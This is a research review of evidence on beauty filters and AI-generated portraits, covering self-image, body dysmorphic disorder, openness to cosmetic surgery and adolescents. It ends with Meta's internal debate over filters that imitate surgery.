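Participants rated the AI portraits 0.21 points higher for photo quality on a 7-point scale. Ratings of how attractive, likable and warm the person seemed rose by only 0.11 points on a 9-point scale (95% confidence interval roughly −0.11 to 0.33), and the result for trustworthiness was almost the same. The portraits looked like slightly better photographs, but they did not clearly improve the impression of the person.

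This result may still be consistent with the finding that generated faces are unusually attractive, because the AI portraits were compared with professional photos and the researchers chose portraits that looked realistic and resembled the subject. An ordinary user may choose a more flattering portrait and compare it with a casual selfie. The data also come from December 2023, so newer models could give different results.

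The experiment measured only what viewers thought. The people in the portraits took no part, so the results can't show whether an AI headshot changes the self-image of the person pictured. A company could cite the study as evidence that an AI headshot can look as professional as a real one, but not that the product is good for users' confidence.

AI faces may also affect how viewers judge other people. Alvero and colleagues ran a hiring simulation in which some participants saw job candidates with AI-generated faces, chosen for their high attractiveness ratings. These participants later rated real candidates as less hireable and less trustworthy. Retouched photographs had no such effect. The experiment didn't test whether people judge their own faces in the same way. If they do, an attractive AI portrait could do harm that light retouching doesn't.

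### Possible benefits in therapy

The most positive reports come from small studies of AI self-portraits as a form of self-reflection. In *Exploring the potential of AI-assisted self-representations in identity-focused art therapy*, Tóth, Kellerwessel and Ujhelyi (2025) asked five women to spend up to 45 minutes making pictures to represent themselves with Midjourney, then interviewed them for about an hour. The women described some pictures as comforting and others as reminders of what they wanted from life.

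Unrequested details could even be useful here. One woman found angry little goblins in a picture of a girl reading peacefully and decided that they stood for her brain, which kept her from studying. An earlier study of 11 people also found that participants enjoyed the process and felt they had learned something about themselves. A larger study of 230 young adults mainly linked negative wording in their prompts to depression scores, so it is more relevant to screening for depression than to whether the process helps people.

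These findings have little bearing on an app that makes flattering likenesses. The five women worked from written prompts without photos or a mirror, and many of their pictures were symbolic, such as a hedgehog in a dark forest. None was receiving psychiatric treatment. The study also had no comparison group, so the long conversation may have helped more than the pictures did; one participant called talking about the images "essential".

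### Which filter findings apply to portraits

As with retouched selfies, customers' satisfaction with their AI portraits doesn't show that they feel better about themselves. Surveys of portrait users will also have trouble separating cause from effect, as filter surveys do.

Social self-comparison probably applies to portraits too, if the portrait is recognisable. People compared themselves with their own slimmed faces in the filter experiment, and the students who retouched their selfies soon processed the edited face much like the original. A picture of oneself as a pirate will probably do less harm than one that looks like a better version of oneself, although the filter evidence for this comes mostly from surveys.

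The size and timing of filter effects are less likely to carry over to AI portraits. When a user turns off a live filter, their real face immediately replaces the improved one. A portrait involves no such switch, but it may stay on a profile for years. Findings about frequent filter use may not apply to someone who buys one set of headshots. The benefit of Memoji doesn't carry over to realistic portraits either, because they don't give people a break from looking at their own face.

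The biggest unknown is how people react to changes they didn't request. A person who asks for a headshot and gets a thinner face may think they look that way in good light, or may take it as a hint that their real face needed fixing. The filter experiments tested neither reaction. A portrait company could test both by randomly giving adult volunteers either its usual portraits or ones it has checked closely for likeness, then asking both groups about their real faces the next day and a month later.

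## Body dysmorphic symptoms and the wish for cosmetic surgery

The most serious harm that people attribute to beauty filters is body dysmorphic disorder (BDD), a psychiatric disorder in which people are preoccupied, to a distressing or disabling degree, with appearance flaws that others barely see or do not see. It affects about 2% of people and usually begins in adolescence (Gupta, Jassi and Krebs, 2023, *The association between social media use and body dysmorphic symptoms*). People discussing filters often treat a diagnosis of BDD, a high score on a symptom questionnaire and a wish for cosmetic surgery as the same thing. Most of the research measures only questionnaire scores or the wish for surgery.

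### A diagnosis, a score and a wish

To be diagnosed with body dysmorphic disorder (BDD), a person must have a preoccupation with their appearance that causes real distress or disrupts their life, and that another disorder, such as anorexia, does not explain better. People with BDD compulsively check their looks and compare them with others'. The psychologist Hilary Weingarden told PsychiatryOnline that in full-blown cases these rituals often take three to eight hours a day.

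Symptom questionnaires also pick up much milder concerns. In *Repeated Mirror Exposure in Individuals With Body Dysmorphic Symptoms*, 23 of 50 participants scored at least 9 out of 21, a common cut-off for students, on the Dysmorphic Concern Questionnaire. Only 11 of the 50 met the diagnostic criteria, which included spending at least an hour a day on their appearance. Those criteria were also assessed by self-report.

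Wanting cosmetic surgery is different from having dysmorphic symptoms, as a national survey in Saudi Arabia illustrates. In *The association between use of social media*, Ateq, Alhajji and Alhusseini (2024) questioned 1,483 adults who used Snapchat or Instagram. High dysmorphic scores were most common at ages 25 to 29 (30%) and least common at 40 and over (19%), but acceptance of cosmetic surgery rose steadily with age. Someone who wants a facelift at 55 may dislike looking older without having dysmorphic symptoms.

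Cazzato and colleagues note that most people who choose a cosmetic procedure are satisfied with it, but that BDD predicts dissatisfaction and repeated requests. Katharine Phillips, a psychiatrist who specialises in BDD, told PsychiatryOnline that cosmetic treatment doesn't work for the disorder because the problem isn't the person's actual appearance. She said that 85% to 90% of patients eventually improve substantially or recover with the right treatment, which combines high doses of certain antidepressants with cognitive behavioural therapy.

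### Where "Snapchat dysmorphia" came from

Tijion Esho, a British cosmetic doctor, coined the term "Snapchat dysmorphia" for patients who wanted to look like their filtered selfies, and newspapers took it up in early 2018. That March, *Is "Snapchat Dysmorphia" a Real Issue?* (Ramphul and Mejias, 2018) summarised the press reports for a medical journal. Several surgeons had heard requests that sounded like descriptions of a filtered picture, and one had a patient who showed them such a picture.

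*Selfies* (Rajanala, Maymone and Vashi, 2018), a commentary published in a facial-surgery journal that August, spread the term most widely. Boston Medical Center (2018), where Vashi worked, promoted it with a press release. The commentary has seven references and no patient data. Its main evidence is a survey of surgeons and a study of adolescent girls, in which those who edited their photos more were also more concerned about their bodies. It cites a newspaper article for the claim that patients now wanted to look like filtered versions of themselves. It also suggests that filtered images "may even act as a trigger" for BDD, but cites no study there.

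Phillips regards Snapchat dysmorphia as a new way for people to check their appearance and present their requests to surgeons, rather than a new disorder. *Body-technology interfaces*, a 2026 review, similarly describes "filter dysmorphia" as a proposed construct that nobody has formally validated as a diagnosis.

### What surgeons' reports can show

In the survey of surgeons by the American Academy of Facial Plastic and Reconstructive Surgery, 55% reported seeing patients who wanted surgery to look better in selfies, up from 42%. Rajanala and colleagues date the 42% figure to 2015, while PsychiatryOnline dates it to one year before the survey, so it is unclear how fast the share rose. In the academy's 2022 survey, the share was 79%.

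These percentages are shares of surgeons, so they are a poor measure of how many patients make such requests. Suppose one patient in 100 mentions selfies. A surgeon who sees 54 patients has a 42% chance of meeting at least one of them, and a surgeon who sees 80 has a 55% chance. The reported rise could therefore occur if surgeons saw more patients, even if what patients want did not change. Surgeons may also have started to notice such requests after newspapers wrote about them.

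The survey also asked about selfies, which may be unfiltered. Holding a phone close to the face distorts the face's proportions in the photo, so a patient may dislike even an unedited selfie.

Individual doctors give more specific accounts. In Boston University's *Social Media–Filtered Pics Can Be Hazardous to Your Health*, Vashi described patients who brought in filtered photos and wanted to change the shape of their face, whiten their teeth or remove a blemish. There is little reason to doubt such accounts, but they can't show whether filters make people more likely to want surgery. Patients used to bring photos of celebrities, and some of those who now bring a filtered selfie would have come anyway. Surgeons also never meet the filter users who have no interest in surgery.

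### What it means to pass a cut-off

Because BDD is uncommon, most people flagged by even a fairly accurate questionnaire won't have it. If a questionnaire were right 90% of the time (an illustrative figure), both for people with BDD and for people without it, then among 1,000 people, 2% of whom have the disorder, it would correctly flag 18 and wrongly flag 98.

| | Has BDD | Does not have BDD | Total |
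|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the cut-off | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Does not pass | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 116 people who pass the cut-off, or about 16%, have BDD.

Four studies have measured the accuracy of the Body Dysmorphic Disorder Questionnaire, a five-question screen. *Epidemiology of body dysmorphic disorder among adolescents* cites three in which it caught every case and correctly cleared 89% to 93% of people without the disorder. *Reliability and Validity of the Self-Report Chinese Version* reports that a Chinese translation also caught every case and correctly cleared 93%. If 2% of the people screened had the disorder, about 16% to 23% of those flagged would have it. All four studies tested psychiatric, skin or plastic-surgery patients, and one had only 46 participants, so the screen may be less accurate among the general public.

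In the Saudi survey, Ateq and colleagues found that 24.4% of participants scored 11 or more on the Dysmorphic Concern Questionnaire, and they describe that group as having BDD. If the true prevalence was 2%, at least 224 of every 244 people above the cut-off did not have the disorder, even if the questionnaire identified everyone who did. A 90%-accurate questionnaire would flag 24.4% of participants only if 18% of all participants had BDD, which is nine times the usual estimate.

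The survey's method probably explains much of the excess. Its participants were volunteers recruited through social media, and its answer options ran from "never" to "all of the time". In the version that Cazzato and colleagues used, people rate how concerned they are compared with others, so a cut-off for one version may not be valid for the other. *The Prevalence and Characteristics of Body Dysmorphic Disorder Among Adults* found that only 7.1% of 392 people in the Saudi city of Makkah met the criteria for BDD.

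A US survey raises the same problem. *Association Between Symptoms of Body Dysmorphia and Social Media Usage*, by Losorelli and colleagues, found that 25.2% of 1,013 adults were positive on the five-question screen, according to Sharma (2026).

False positives can also create a misleading link with filter use. Suppose filters make people slightly more self-conscious but don't cause BDD, and the questionnaire therefore wrongly flags 15% of heavy users without the disorder instead of 10%. Among 1,000 heavy users, it would flag 165 people instead of 116, including those who do have BDD. Heavy users would be 42% more likely to screen positive, even though filters had caused no additional cases.

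A high score is more likely to indicate BDD where the disorder is more common. If 15% of a surgeon's patients had BDD, the same 90%-accurate questionnaire would be right about 61% of those it flagged, which would justify a proper interview before any operation. A platform that screened its users could reasonably offer information about BDD to everyone who scored above the cut-off, but it would usually be wrong if it told them they had the disorder.

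### Filter use and symptom scores

In the Saudi survey, people who always used filters on their selfies averaged 8.56 on the dysmorphic questionnaire, compared with 4.69 for selfie-takers who never did, a fairly large gap of about 0.7 standard deviations. People who sometimes used filters averaged 5.84, so most of the gap is between them and those who always did. Sharing selfies had no clear link with symptoms.

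Ateq and colleagues did not adjust these averages for gender. Women were about twice as likely as men to score above the cut-off, so if they also used more filters, gender would account for part of the gap.

A Canadian study of 912 adolescents and young adults looked at muscle dysmorphia, a form of body dysmorphic disorder in which people worry that they aren't muscular enough. The study adjusted for gender and other demographic differences. Medical Xpress' *Study shows link between photo filter use and muscle dysmorphia among teens* (2024) reports that filter use was associated with more symptoms. But only 8.3% of the sample, or about 76 people, used filters often or constantly, according to PsyPost's *Muscle dysmorphia linked to use of social media photo filters*.

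Not every study finds a link. Mancin, Cerea and colleagues (2024) compared 149 female students in Italy who used Instagram filters frequently, occasionally or never. On a 40-item questionnaire about BDD symptoms, the frequent users averaged 117 and the non-users 109, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Body appreciation was nearly identical in the three groups. But frequent users compared their looks with other people's more and cared more about being attractive.

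With 55 people in each group, the difference in symptoms was about 0.24 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.14 to 0.61. A gap as wide as the Saudi one is therefore doubtful, but a moderate one is still possible. The study also counted every kind of filter, including those that don't alter the face, which could hide a link with beauty filters.

Studies of social media use more broadly also give mixed results. Khalki and Helaoui (2026), in *Social Media Use and Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, reviewed 34 papers and reported a consistent correlation between social media use and dysmorphic symptoms. But *Association between beauty standards shaped by social media and body dysmorphia*, a study of Egyptian medical students, linked positive screens for body dysmorphia to mainly text-based platforms such as WhatsApp rather than to Instagram or YouTube. Edited pictures do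 not easily explain that result, although the students may have had other reasons to spend time on WhatsApp, such as coordinating their studies.

Studies that follow people over time provide stronger evidence, but they haven't measured BDD. The six-month study of Chinese women linked filter use to later appearance anxiety, and anxiety to later filter use. In a similar study of 767 Chinese adolescents, which Wang and colleagues reported in *Abstracts from the 17th annual conference* (2019), selfie-editing generally predicted a rise in dissatisfaction with face and body six months later. Such dissatisfaction is far more common than BDD, and most people who have it never develop the disorder.

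### Filter use and openness to surgery

People who use filters also tend to be more open to cosmetic surgery. In the Saudi national survey, constant filter users averaged 2.00 on the Acceptance of Cosmetic Surgery Scale, compared with 1.34 for selfie-takers who never used filters, a gap of about 0.6 standard deviations. The raw scores are hard to interpret because they fall below the 15-to-75 range the paper gives for the scale. Time spent on Instagram and Snapchat had no clear link with acceptance, so the result doesn't simply reflect heavy use of those apps.

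Alharbi, Muaddi and colleagues (2026), in *Social media exposure and its association with acceptance of cosmetic surgery*, found a smaller difference among 1,206 women in Jazan, in south-west Saudi Arabia. Women who used photo-editing apps scored 5.33 points higher than those who didn't on a version of the scale that runs from 15 to 105 (95% confidence interval 2.35 to 8.31). That is about 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly a third of a point on each seven-point question. Following beauty experts was associated with a difference more than twice as large, 11.85 points.

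The paper's tables label the editing question "Photo editing increases picture sharing". A woman who edits all her photos but would have posted them anyway might answer no, so the 5.33 points may not apply to editing-app users in general.

Before adjustment, the median scores of the two groups were 16 points apart. Much of that gap therefore seems to reflect other differences between the women, such as age, income and whom they followed. The adjustment could also have removed part of a real effect. For example, if editing leads women to compare themselves with influencers, adjusting for that comparison hides part of editing's effect. Alharbi and colleagues consider it equally plausible that women who already accept surgery seek out beauty content.

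Neither survey recorded whether participants later had an operation. Less research has been done with people closer to that decision, and it has looked at social media rather than filters. *Prevalence and Predictors of Positive Screening of Body Dysmorphic Disorder*, a 2025 study of 250 women seeking cosmetic procedures in eastern Saudi Arabia, found that 28.8% screened positive for BDD. Women who spent more than three hours a day on social media had about four times the odds of a positive screen as those who spent less than an hour.

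That 28.8% is almost the same as the 29% of women above the cut-off in the national survey, which recruited from the general public. BDD should be more common among women seeking procedures, so one or both questionnaires may mainly be detecting ordinary dissatisfaction. But the surveys may have used different questionnaires, so the match could be a coincidence.

### Seeing oneself in an enhanced face

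In the blending experiment by Cazzato and colleagues, 30 young women judged mixtures of their own face and the faces of strangers with fillers. The experiment also tested whether dysmorphic concerns and openness to surgery are associated with a less definite sense of one's own face. The women switched from "me" to "the other woman" when the blend was about 81% stranger if it appeared for half a second, and about 20% stranger if it appeared for two seconds.

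In the half-second condition, women with more dysmorphic concerns accepted more of the stranger's face as their own (a correlation of 0.59), as did women who were more open to surgery (0.55). The two questionnaires correlated at 0.69 with each other, so these findings are not independent. With 30 participants, the first correlation could plausibly be between about 0.3 and 0.8.

The pattern reversed in the two-second condition, where women with higher scores accepted less of the stranger's face. The paper reports these correlations as significant after correction for multiple tests, but they were not, because their p-values were 0.035 and 0.047 and the corrected threshold was 0.025.

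The experiment can't show that the fillers mattered, because no participants saw their faces blended with those of women who hadn't had fillers. Some participants may also have tended to press "me" whenever they were unsure. The women never saw an enhanced version of their own face, which is what a filter provides. Blending people's own unedited and filtered photos would be closer to a test of filters, especially with an equally altered but unflattering version for comparison.

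### What would show that filters cause BDD

The most convincing evidence would come from a trial that randomly assigned people without BDD to keep or give up beauty filters for a year or more. Clinicians who didn't know each person's group would interview everyone at the start and end and count the new cases. No published study appears to have done this. The slimming-filter experiment measured dysmorphic thoughts only immediately after a single session, and it didn't diagnose anyone.

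Such a trial would have to be very large because new cases are rare. If 5 in 1,000 people without filters developed BDD within a year and filters doubled that to 10, researchers would need about 4,700 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A cheaper option would be to follow a large group of young people for several years, measure their filter use from app records, and give a clinical interview to anyone who reached a screening cut-off. This could show whether filter use comes before the disorder, but it couldn't fully rule out a shared cause such as perfectionism.

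Whether filters worsen BDD in people who already have it is a separate question and easier to study. Phillips thinks new cultural trends can become part of a disorder's symptoms and may aggravate it. Weingarden describes filtered selfies as a ritual that briefly relieves anxiety but prolongs it over time, much as checking a mirror does. Researchers could test this by asking a randomly chosen half of a group of patients to stop using filters for a month while continuing their normal treatment. About 64 patients in each half would be enough to detect a medium-sized difference in symptoms.

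## Effects on adolescents

No published study appears to have randomly assigned people under 18 to see their own faces through a beauty filter. The randomised experiments reviewed by Soman and colleagues, including those with the slimming filter and the virtual makeup, were done with adults or university students. Evidence about teenagers comes mostly from surveys, plus some experiments in which they looked at pictures of other people.

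### Why age may matter

*Navigating Beauty Standards on Social Media*, a 2025 study of Czech adolescents, gives several reasons to expect teenagers to be sensitive about their looks. Puberty typically moves girls away from the thin ideal and boys closer to the muscular one. Teenagers also become better at imagining how others see them, just as they start dating and their standing among their peers matters more. They are still working out who they are, and their looks are part of that. Social media use rises quickly from age 12, so many of them first encounter filters during these changes.

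Body dysmorphic disorder also usually begins in adolescence. This makes the possible harm from filters more serious, but it makes surveys easier to misread. If filter use and dysmorphic symptoms both become more common between 12 and 16 for unrelated reasons, a survey covering those ages will find a correlation between them. Adjusting for age only partly solves the problem, because two 13-year-olds can be at very different stages of puberty.

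Whether filters affect teenagers more than adults is unknown, since nobody seems to have tested both groups with the same filter and the same questions. If a filter lowered body satisfaction by 0.4 standard deviations in teenagers and 0.2 in adults, a study would need about 800 people in each of four groups (teenagers and adults, with and without the filter), or 3,200 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Even if a study found a difference, it might come mostly from growing up with filters, as today's teenagers did, rather than from being young.

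Studies that mix ages don't show whether adolescents are unusually vulnerable unless researchers analyse the ages separately. For example, *Editing selfies, eroding satisfaction* (Feng, He and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,160 Chinese women aged 16 to 43 three times over a year. An average across that range could look much the same whether or not the 16-year-olds were unusually vulnerable.

### Experiments with pictures of other girls

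In 2018, Kleemans and colleagues published an experiment with 144 girls aged 14 to 18. Each girl saw either original Instagram selfies or versions with retouched skin and reshaped bodies. The girls who saw the manipulated versions reported worse body image afterwards, particularly if they tended to compare themselves with others. They also rated the manipulated photos more positively than the other group rated the originals.

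Because the girls were randomly assigned to the photos they saw, this experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than any survey of teenagers. But the photos were of other people, so it tested what may happen when a girl scrolls past edited selfies and can't show what happens when she edits her own. The experiment was also fairly small. With about 72 girls in each group, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.47 standard deviations or more, and studies of that size tend to overestimate the effects they find.

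*Like for Like* (Milson, 2019) followed up the experiment and criticised its methods, but it was an unpublished undergraduate project and is weak evidence either way. A larger repeat by an independent team would be more useful.

The result matters to a company even if its filter never harms the person using it, because other teenagers see the pictures. *Augmented youth* (2025) surveyed 797 Dutch adolescents aged 12 to 18 and found that the AR-filtered photos and videos they received came mostly from people close to them. However, the participants used filters infrequently and favoured text overlays and fantasy transformations, so much of what they saw was probably less likely to invite comparison than the selfies in the experiment.

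### Following teenagers over time

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *The longitudinal and reciprocal relationships between selfie activities and self-objectification*, surveyed the 767 Chinese adolescents mentioned in the previous section. Editing selfies and viewing other people's predicted more self-objectification six months later, but posting selfies did not. According to NewsLab's summary of the full study, the students were aged 12 to 19, and those who were more dissatisfied with their faces went on to edit more. The link ran in both directions, as it did with the Chinese women.

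The finding about posting fits the idea that harm comes from inspecting one's own face. *Digital Media Use and Youth Body Image* (2026), a research digest, similarly concludes that taking and editing selfies is more harmful to children than posting them. However, Wang and colleagues could not show that editing causes harm, because they did not randomly assign anyone to edit. Their questions about editing also covered cropping, so a student who cropped a messy bedroom out of a picture would have counted as editing.

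*Reel life*, a Macquarie University thesis on Australian adolescents, found less cause for worry. Editing did not directly predict whether a teenager would meet the criteria for an eating disorder, or how concerned they would be about their weight and shape two years later. Concern about weight and shape did not directly predict editing either.

The thesis does report indirect links. In one analysis, teenagers who were more concerned about their weight and shape self-objectified more a year later, and those who self-objectified more were editing more a year after that. In another, editing was associated with later weight and shape concerns, which were associated with eating disorders. This second path seems hard to reconcile with the finding that editing did not predict those concerns after two years, although a link could appear after one year and then fade.

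The Chinese and Australian results may both be right. Wang and colleagues asked about faces as well as bodies, while the Australian study's questions covered weight and shape, which most filters don't change. An effect might also last six months but disappear within two years.

The Czech study used a stricter test. It surveyed about 2,500 adolescents three times, which let the researchers separate lasting differences between people from changes within one person. They found no evidence that teenagers who were more active than usual became more dissatisfied than usual. Stable traits such as perfectionism are less likely to distort this comparison than the one in Wang and colleagues' study. But the researchers measured appearance-related activity on social media in general, so they could have missed an effect of filters.

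#### Effects within days or hours

Surveys six months apart can miss a bad mood that lasts an afternoon. *Adolescents' Augmented Reality Filter Usage on Social Media, Developmental Process, and Well-Being* (Szambolics, Maloș and Balaban, 2023) cites research by Beyens and colleagues on these short-term changes. After passive use, such as scrolling through other people's posts, 46% of the teenagers felt better, 44% felt no different and 10% felt worse. Beyens and colleagues emphasise that the effect varies widely between adolescents, so a few could suffer real harm even if the average effect is small. Their research covered social media as a whole, and no diary study of teenagers appears to have isolated the effect of beauty filters.

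*A scoping literature review of the associations between highly visual social media* describes the evidence on photo editing as mixed. Some studies found no significant link with body dissatisfaction. In others, people who edited photos without posting them immediately became less concerned about their weight and shape, and later felt less sad. These results seem nearly opposite to those of Wang and colleagues, since editing alone looks helpful here. The difference may be one of timing, because fixing a flaw in a photo could bring brief relief and still train someone to look for flaws. The short-term findings aren't specific to teenagers, however, so they only justify running a similar study with that age group.

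### One-off surveys

*Protect me from my selfie*, by Lonergan, Bussey and colleagues, reports the largest survey of photo editing among teenagers, with 4,209 students at 13 Australian schools. The students rated how often they edited pictures of themselves in each of ten ways, such as making part of the body look larger or smaller. Those who edited more had higher odds of meeting the criteria for anorexia or bulimia (including milder forms of each), night eating syndrome and purging disorder, but not binge eating disorder. The analysis adjusted for age, body mass index and other selfie habits.

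About a fifth of the students met the criteria for an eating disorder. The researchers used questionnaires, not clinical interviews, so the result is probably best treated as a link between editing and symptoms. They suggest that editing may be an online version of the checking and camouflaging that people with eating disorders do offline. If so, some of the link exists because teenagers who are already ill edit more.

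Students who avoided posting photos of themselves also had higher odds of most of the disorders. A company that studies only the teenagers who use its filter would miss this group. A teenager who never posts selfies may still be uncomfortable with how they look.

*Selfies and social media* (McLean, Paxton and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 101 Australian girls with an average age of 13. Girls who edited pictures of themselves more before sharing them were more dissatisfied with their bodies, restricted their eating more, and judged themselves more by their weight and shape. These links remained after adjustment for media exposure and for how far the girls had adopted the thin ideal, so heavy media use is less likely to explain them. However, a single survey cannot show whether the editing or the concerns about body and eating came first.

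*Photo editing and the risk of anorexia nervosa among children and adolescents*, a 2024 review, began with 98 records and kept only two, the studies by Lonergan and colleagues and by McLean and colleagues. It misreports the first as finding a higher risk of eating disorders mainly among boys. The gender difference in that study concerned avoiding posting selfies, not editing them, and it applied only to anorexia, for which just 14 boys met the criteria.

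Recent surveys include more direct questions about filters. In *Role of Social Media in the Rising Body Dissatisfaction and Dysmorphia*, a 2025 survey, adolescents who always used filters on their selfies had higher dysmorphic concern scores than those who rarely did. This pattern resembles the one among Saudi adults and has the same possible explanations.

*Assessing photo-specific social media, body dissatisfaction, anxiety, and depression* surveyed 511 people in Pakistan, of whom only 97 were aged 16 to 18. Participants who considered filters more important were more dissatisfied with their bodies, but how often they used filters did not significantly predict dissatisfaction in the same analysis. The two answers probably overlap a good deal, so this result can't rule out an effect of frequent use. Someone who calls filters extremely important may also just be reporting that she dislikes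 how she looks without one.

Age did not significantly predict dissatisfaction in that survey, but this doesn't show whether filters affect younger people more. Testing that would require comparing the link between filters and dissatisfaction at different ages. The researchers also excluded people with a diagnosed mental health condition, including eating disorders, so their results can't show how filters relate to dissatisfaction in the group clinicians worry about most.

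### Girls, boys and groups at higher risk

Girls edit their photos more than boys do. In Lonergan and colleagues' survey, the gap was 0.47 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen girl would edit more than a randomly chosen boy about 63% of the time. The link between editing and eating disorders did not differ significantly between girls and boys, so a boy who edits a lot may deserve as much concern as a girl who does, even though fewer boys edit that much.

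In *Filters and Fillers*, Maes and de Lenne (2022) surveyed 333 Belgian adolescents, with an average age of 16, about filters and cosmetic surgery. Those who used face filters more were more willing to consider having surgery and more accepting of it for social reasons. Using body filters was linked only to accepting surgery for social reasons, and only among girls. However, the survey included fewer than 100 boys, so it could easily have missed a correlation below about 0.28 among them. Szambolics and colleagues cite the survey as proof that face filters increased acceptance of surgery, but a single survey can't prove that.

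There is little evidence on whether beauty filters affect adolescents differently by ethnicity. If some filters do push faces toward European features, they change some teenagers' faces more than others', but this doesn't show that those teenagers feel worse as a result. Digital Wellness Lab describes US research in which Latina adolescents who often viewed less diverse mainstream media developed a more negative body image, but that research was not about filters.

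Samples diverse enough to investigate this already exist. *Longitudinal Change in Appearance-Related Social Media Consciousness and Depressive Symptoms* (2024) followed 1,594 Americans aged 11 to 15 (37% Latine, 33% white and 18% Black) and measured how preoccupied they were with their appearance online. Adding a few questions about filters to a similar study would cost little.

The same gap exists for sexuality and gender identity. Smith, Ahuvia and colleagues note in *Randomized trial of a digital single-session intervention for body image* that LGBTQ+ young people have disproportionately high rates of eating disorders and depression. That is a reason to study them separately, but it doesn't predict what the studies would find. Some may be more vulnerable to a beauty ideal, while others may value a tool that shows them a face closer to how they see themselves.

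### What teenagers say

Mia Lerner, a 17-year-old body image activist in California, told NPR's *When a teen posts a selfie, how much filter is 'too much'* (2026) that experimenting with beauty filters contributed to her eating disorder. She had also used AI to change her nose in a photo and thought her face looked better that way, "but I'm still living with this nose that I see in the mirror". One person's account can't establish what caused an eating disorder, but hers clearly describes self-discrepancy and shows how an edit can leave someone dissatisfied with a particular feature.

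Szambolics and colleagues heard a wider range of views in four focus groups with 40 teenagers aged 14 to 18, held at a university summer school in July 2022. Many of the teenagers used filters to joke with friends in private messages, and one called filters a "remedy for boredom". Girls talked more about beautifying filters and boys about funny ones, and some boys criticised girls for using beautifying filters too much.

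Participants also described pressure. A 17-year-old boy said that followers had abused him for being obese and for not using filters. A 15-year-old girl said she would be sad if she could no longer find the filter she often used. Most participants accepted moderate use, as long as people still looked like themselves.

The researchers conclude that filters can increase self-esteem and help teenagers socialise. The claim about socialising is easy to believe, since participants described using filters that way. The claim about self-esteem depends on teenagers judging how filters affect them in front of their peers, where it may have been easier to praise self-acceptance than to admit to relying on a beauty filter.

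Younger children think about filters too. *Digital Media Use and Youth Body Image* reports that 62% of girls aged 10 to 12 occasionally thought about using one, and that 34% hesitated to share unfiltered pictures. Beauty was only part of filters' early appeal. MIT Technology Review's *Beauty filters are changing the way young girls see themselves* (2021) describes how Snapchat's lenses delighted one girl's group of middle-school friends when they arrived in 2015.

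### Whether subtle edits invite more comparison

Lerner told NPR that she can dismiss an obviously AI-generated picture because she knows she can't compare herself to it. She finds it much easier to compare herself with people in videos who are "just slightly edited". If she is right, removing only extreme filters would leave an important source of comparison in place. The August 2026 settlement between Meta and 47 US states leaves subtle smoothing available to teenagers.

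No published study appears to have tested this by showing teenagers the same edit at different strengths. The experiment by Kleemans and colleagues comes closest. The girls noticed the filters and effects in the manipulated photos but were poor at noticing reshaped bodies, and the photos still worsened their body image, which is consistent with Lerner's account. However, the manipulated photos combined retouching with reshaping, and no group saw an obviously fake version, so the experiment can't show which edits worsened body image.

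Teenagers may also overestimate how well they can spot an edit. Several months before Bold Glamour appeared, a 14-year-old in the focus groups said that technology could not yet hide the difference between a filter and a normal picture.

A proper test would randomly assign teenagers to watch an unedited, slightly edited, moderately edited or obviously edited version of the same short videos. Researchers would ask how much participants compared themselves with the person on screen, and only afterwards whether they thought the video was edited. If Lerner's account is right, teenagers would compare themselves more with the person in the slightly edited version than in the obviously edited one, and the difference would be largest among those who didn't notice the slight edit.

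### How researchers could study minors' own faces

An experiment that put beauty filters on teenagers' own faces would need their agreement and, in most places, a parent's permission. Lonergan and colleagues let parents opt their children out of a questionnaire, but an ethics committee would probably want parents to opt in to a study that might make a child feel worse about their face. Researchers would also have to protect the images, let participants stop at any point and explain any cover story soon afterwards. They might exclude anyone with an eating disorder or body dysmorphic disorder, which would make the study safer but less informative about those at greatest risk.

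Randomised studies are still possible within these limits. Kleemans and colleagues exposed girls to manipulated photos that worsened their body image, and Smith and colleagues ran a randomised trial of a short online programme meant to improve body image in LGBTQ+ adolescents. A study of filters could follow the second model without exposing anyone to edits they weren't already seeing, by recruiting teenagers who already use beauty filters and asking a randomly chosen half to stop for a month.

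One difficulty is that adolescents use filters socially. In *Augmented youth*, adolescents used them more if they had more friends who did and if they were more afraid of missing out. A girl who gives up filters alone may feel worse because she is left out of her friends' jokes or because hers is the only unedited face in the group chat. Assigning whole school classes instead of individual students would reduce this problem but require more students, since classmates tend to resemble each other. If 5% of the variation in body satisfaction lies between classes of 25, detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations would take about 880 students (roughly 35 classes) in each group instead of 400.

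## Who gets the feature, and how it is set by default

Without any experiment that tests beauty filters on teenagers' own faces, companies have had to decide whether to let teenagers use them. They also have to choose whether a filter is on by default, how strong it is, what to call it, how to remind people that it is running, and whether outside creators may add effects. Lawsuits against Meta have made public an unusual amount of its reasoning on several of these choices.

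### Meta's dispute over surgery-like filters

In 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, banned Instagram effects that openly promoted cosmetic surgery, such as those that drew a surgeon's marker lines on the face. It also temporarily blocked a wider group of filters that imitated the results of surgery. Its executives then argued for months about whether to lift the block.

Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified in February 2026 that the company had tried to allow only effects that people could recreate with makeup. "In practice, we had trouble defining that line," he said, according to Rolling Stone India.

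The Star's *Instagram chief defends youth mental health decisions at trial* (2026) describes emails shown to the jury in which Meta staff disagreed about lifting the ban. Instagram's policy, communications and well-being teams wanted to keep it while they gathered more data on potential harm to teenage girls. Nick Clegg, then vice president of global affairs, warned that if Meta lifted the ban, "We would - rightly - be accused of putting growth over responsibility". But Andrew Bosworth, now chief technology officer, questioned whether there was enough data showing harm. John Hegeman, another senior executive, thought the approach focused too much on the United States and warned that a blanket ban could make Meta less competitive in Asian markets.

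*Zuckerberg, Mosseri & Top Tech Execs Testify in Social Media Addiction Trials*, an account by the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, a campaign group critical of Meta, describes an internal Meta memo that set out two options. Keeping the ban on the filters would ease well-being concerns and avoid regulatory risk, but limit growth. Lifting the ban but not recommending the filters to users would limit growth less, but leave a "notable well-being risk". Mosseri chose the second option.

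Outside experts mostly favoured caution. One employee wrote that those consulted were "nearly unanimous on the harm here". The states suing Meta quoted this line in their complaint, and it appears in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Largely Denying in Part Meta's Motion to Dismiss*. Mark Lanier, a lawyer for a young woman suing Meta, told a Los Angeles jury that all 18 experts had raised concerns, according to Education Week (2026). This agreement is a good reason to take the risk seriously, but it can't show how large the harm is.

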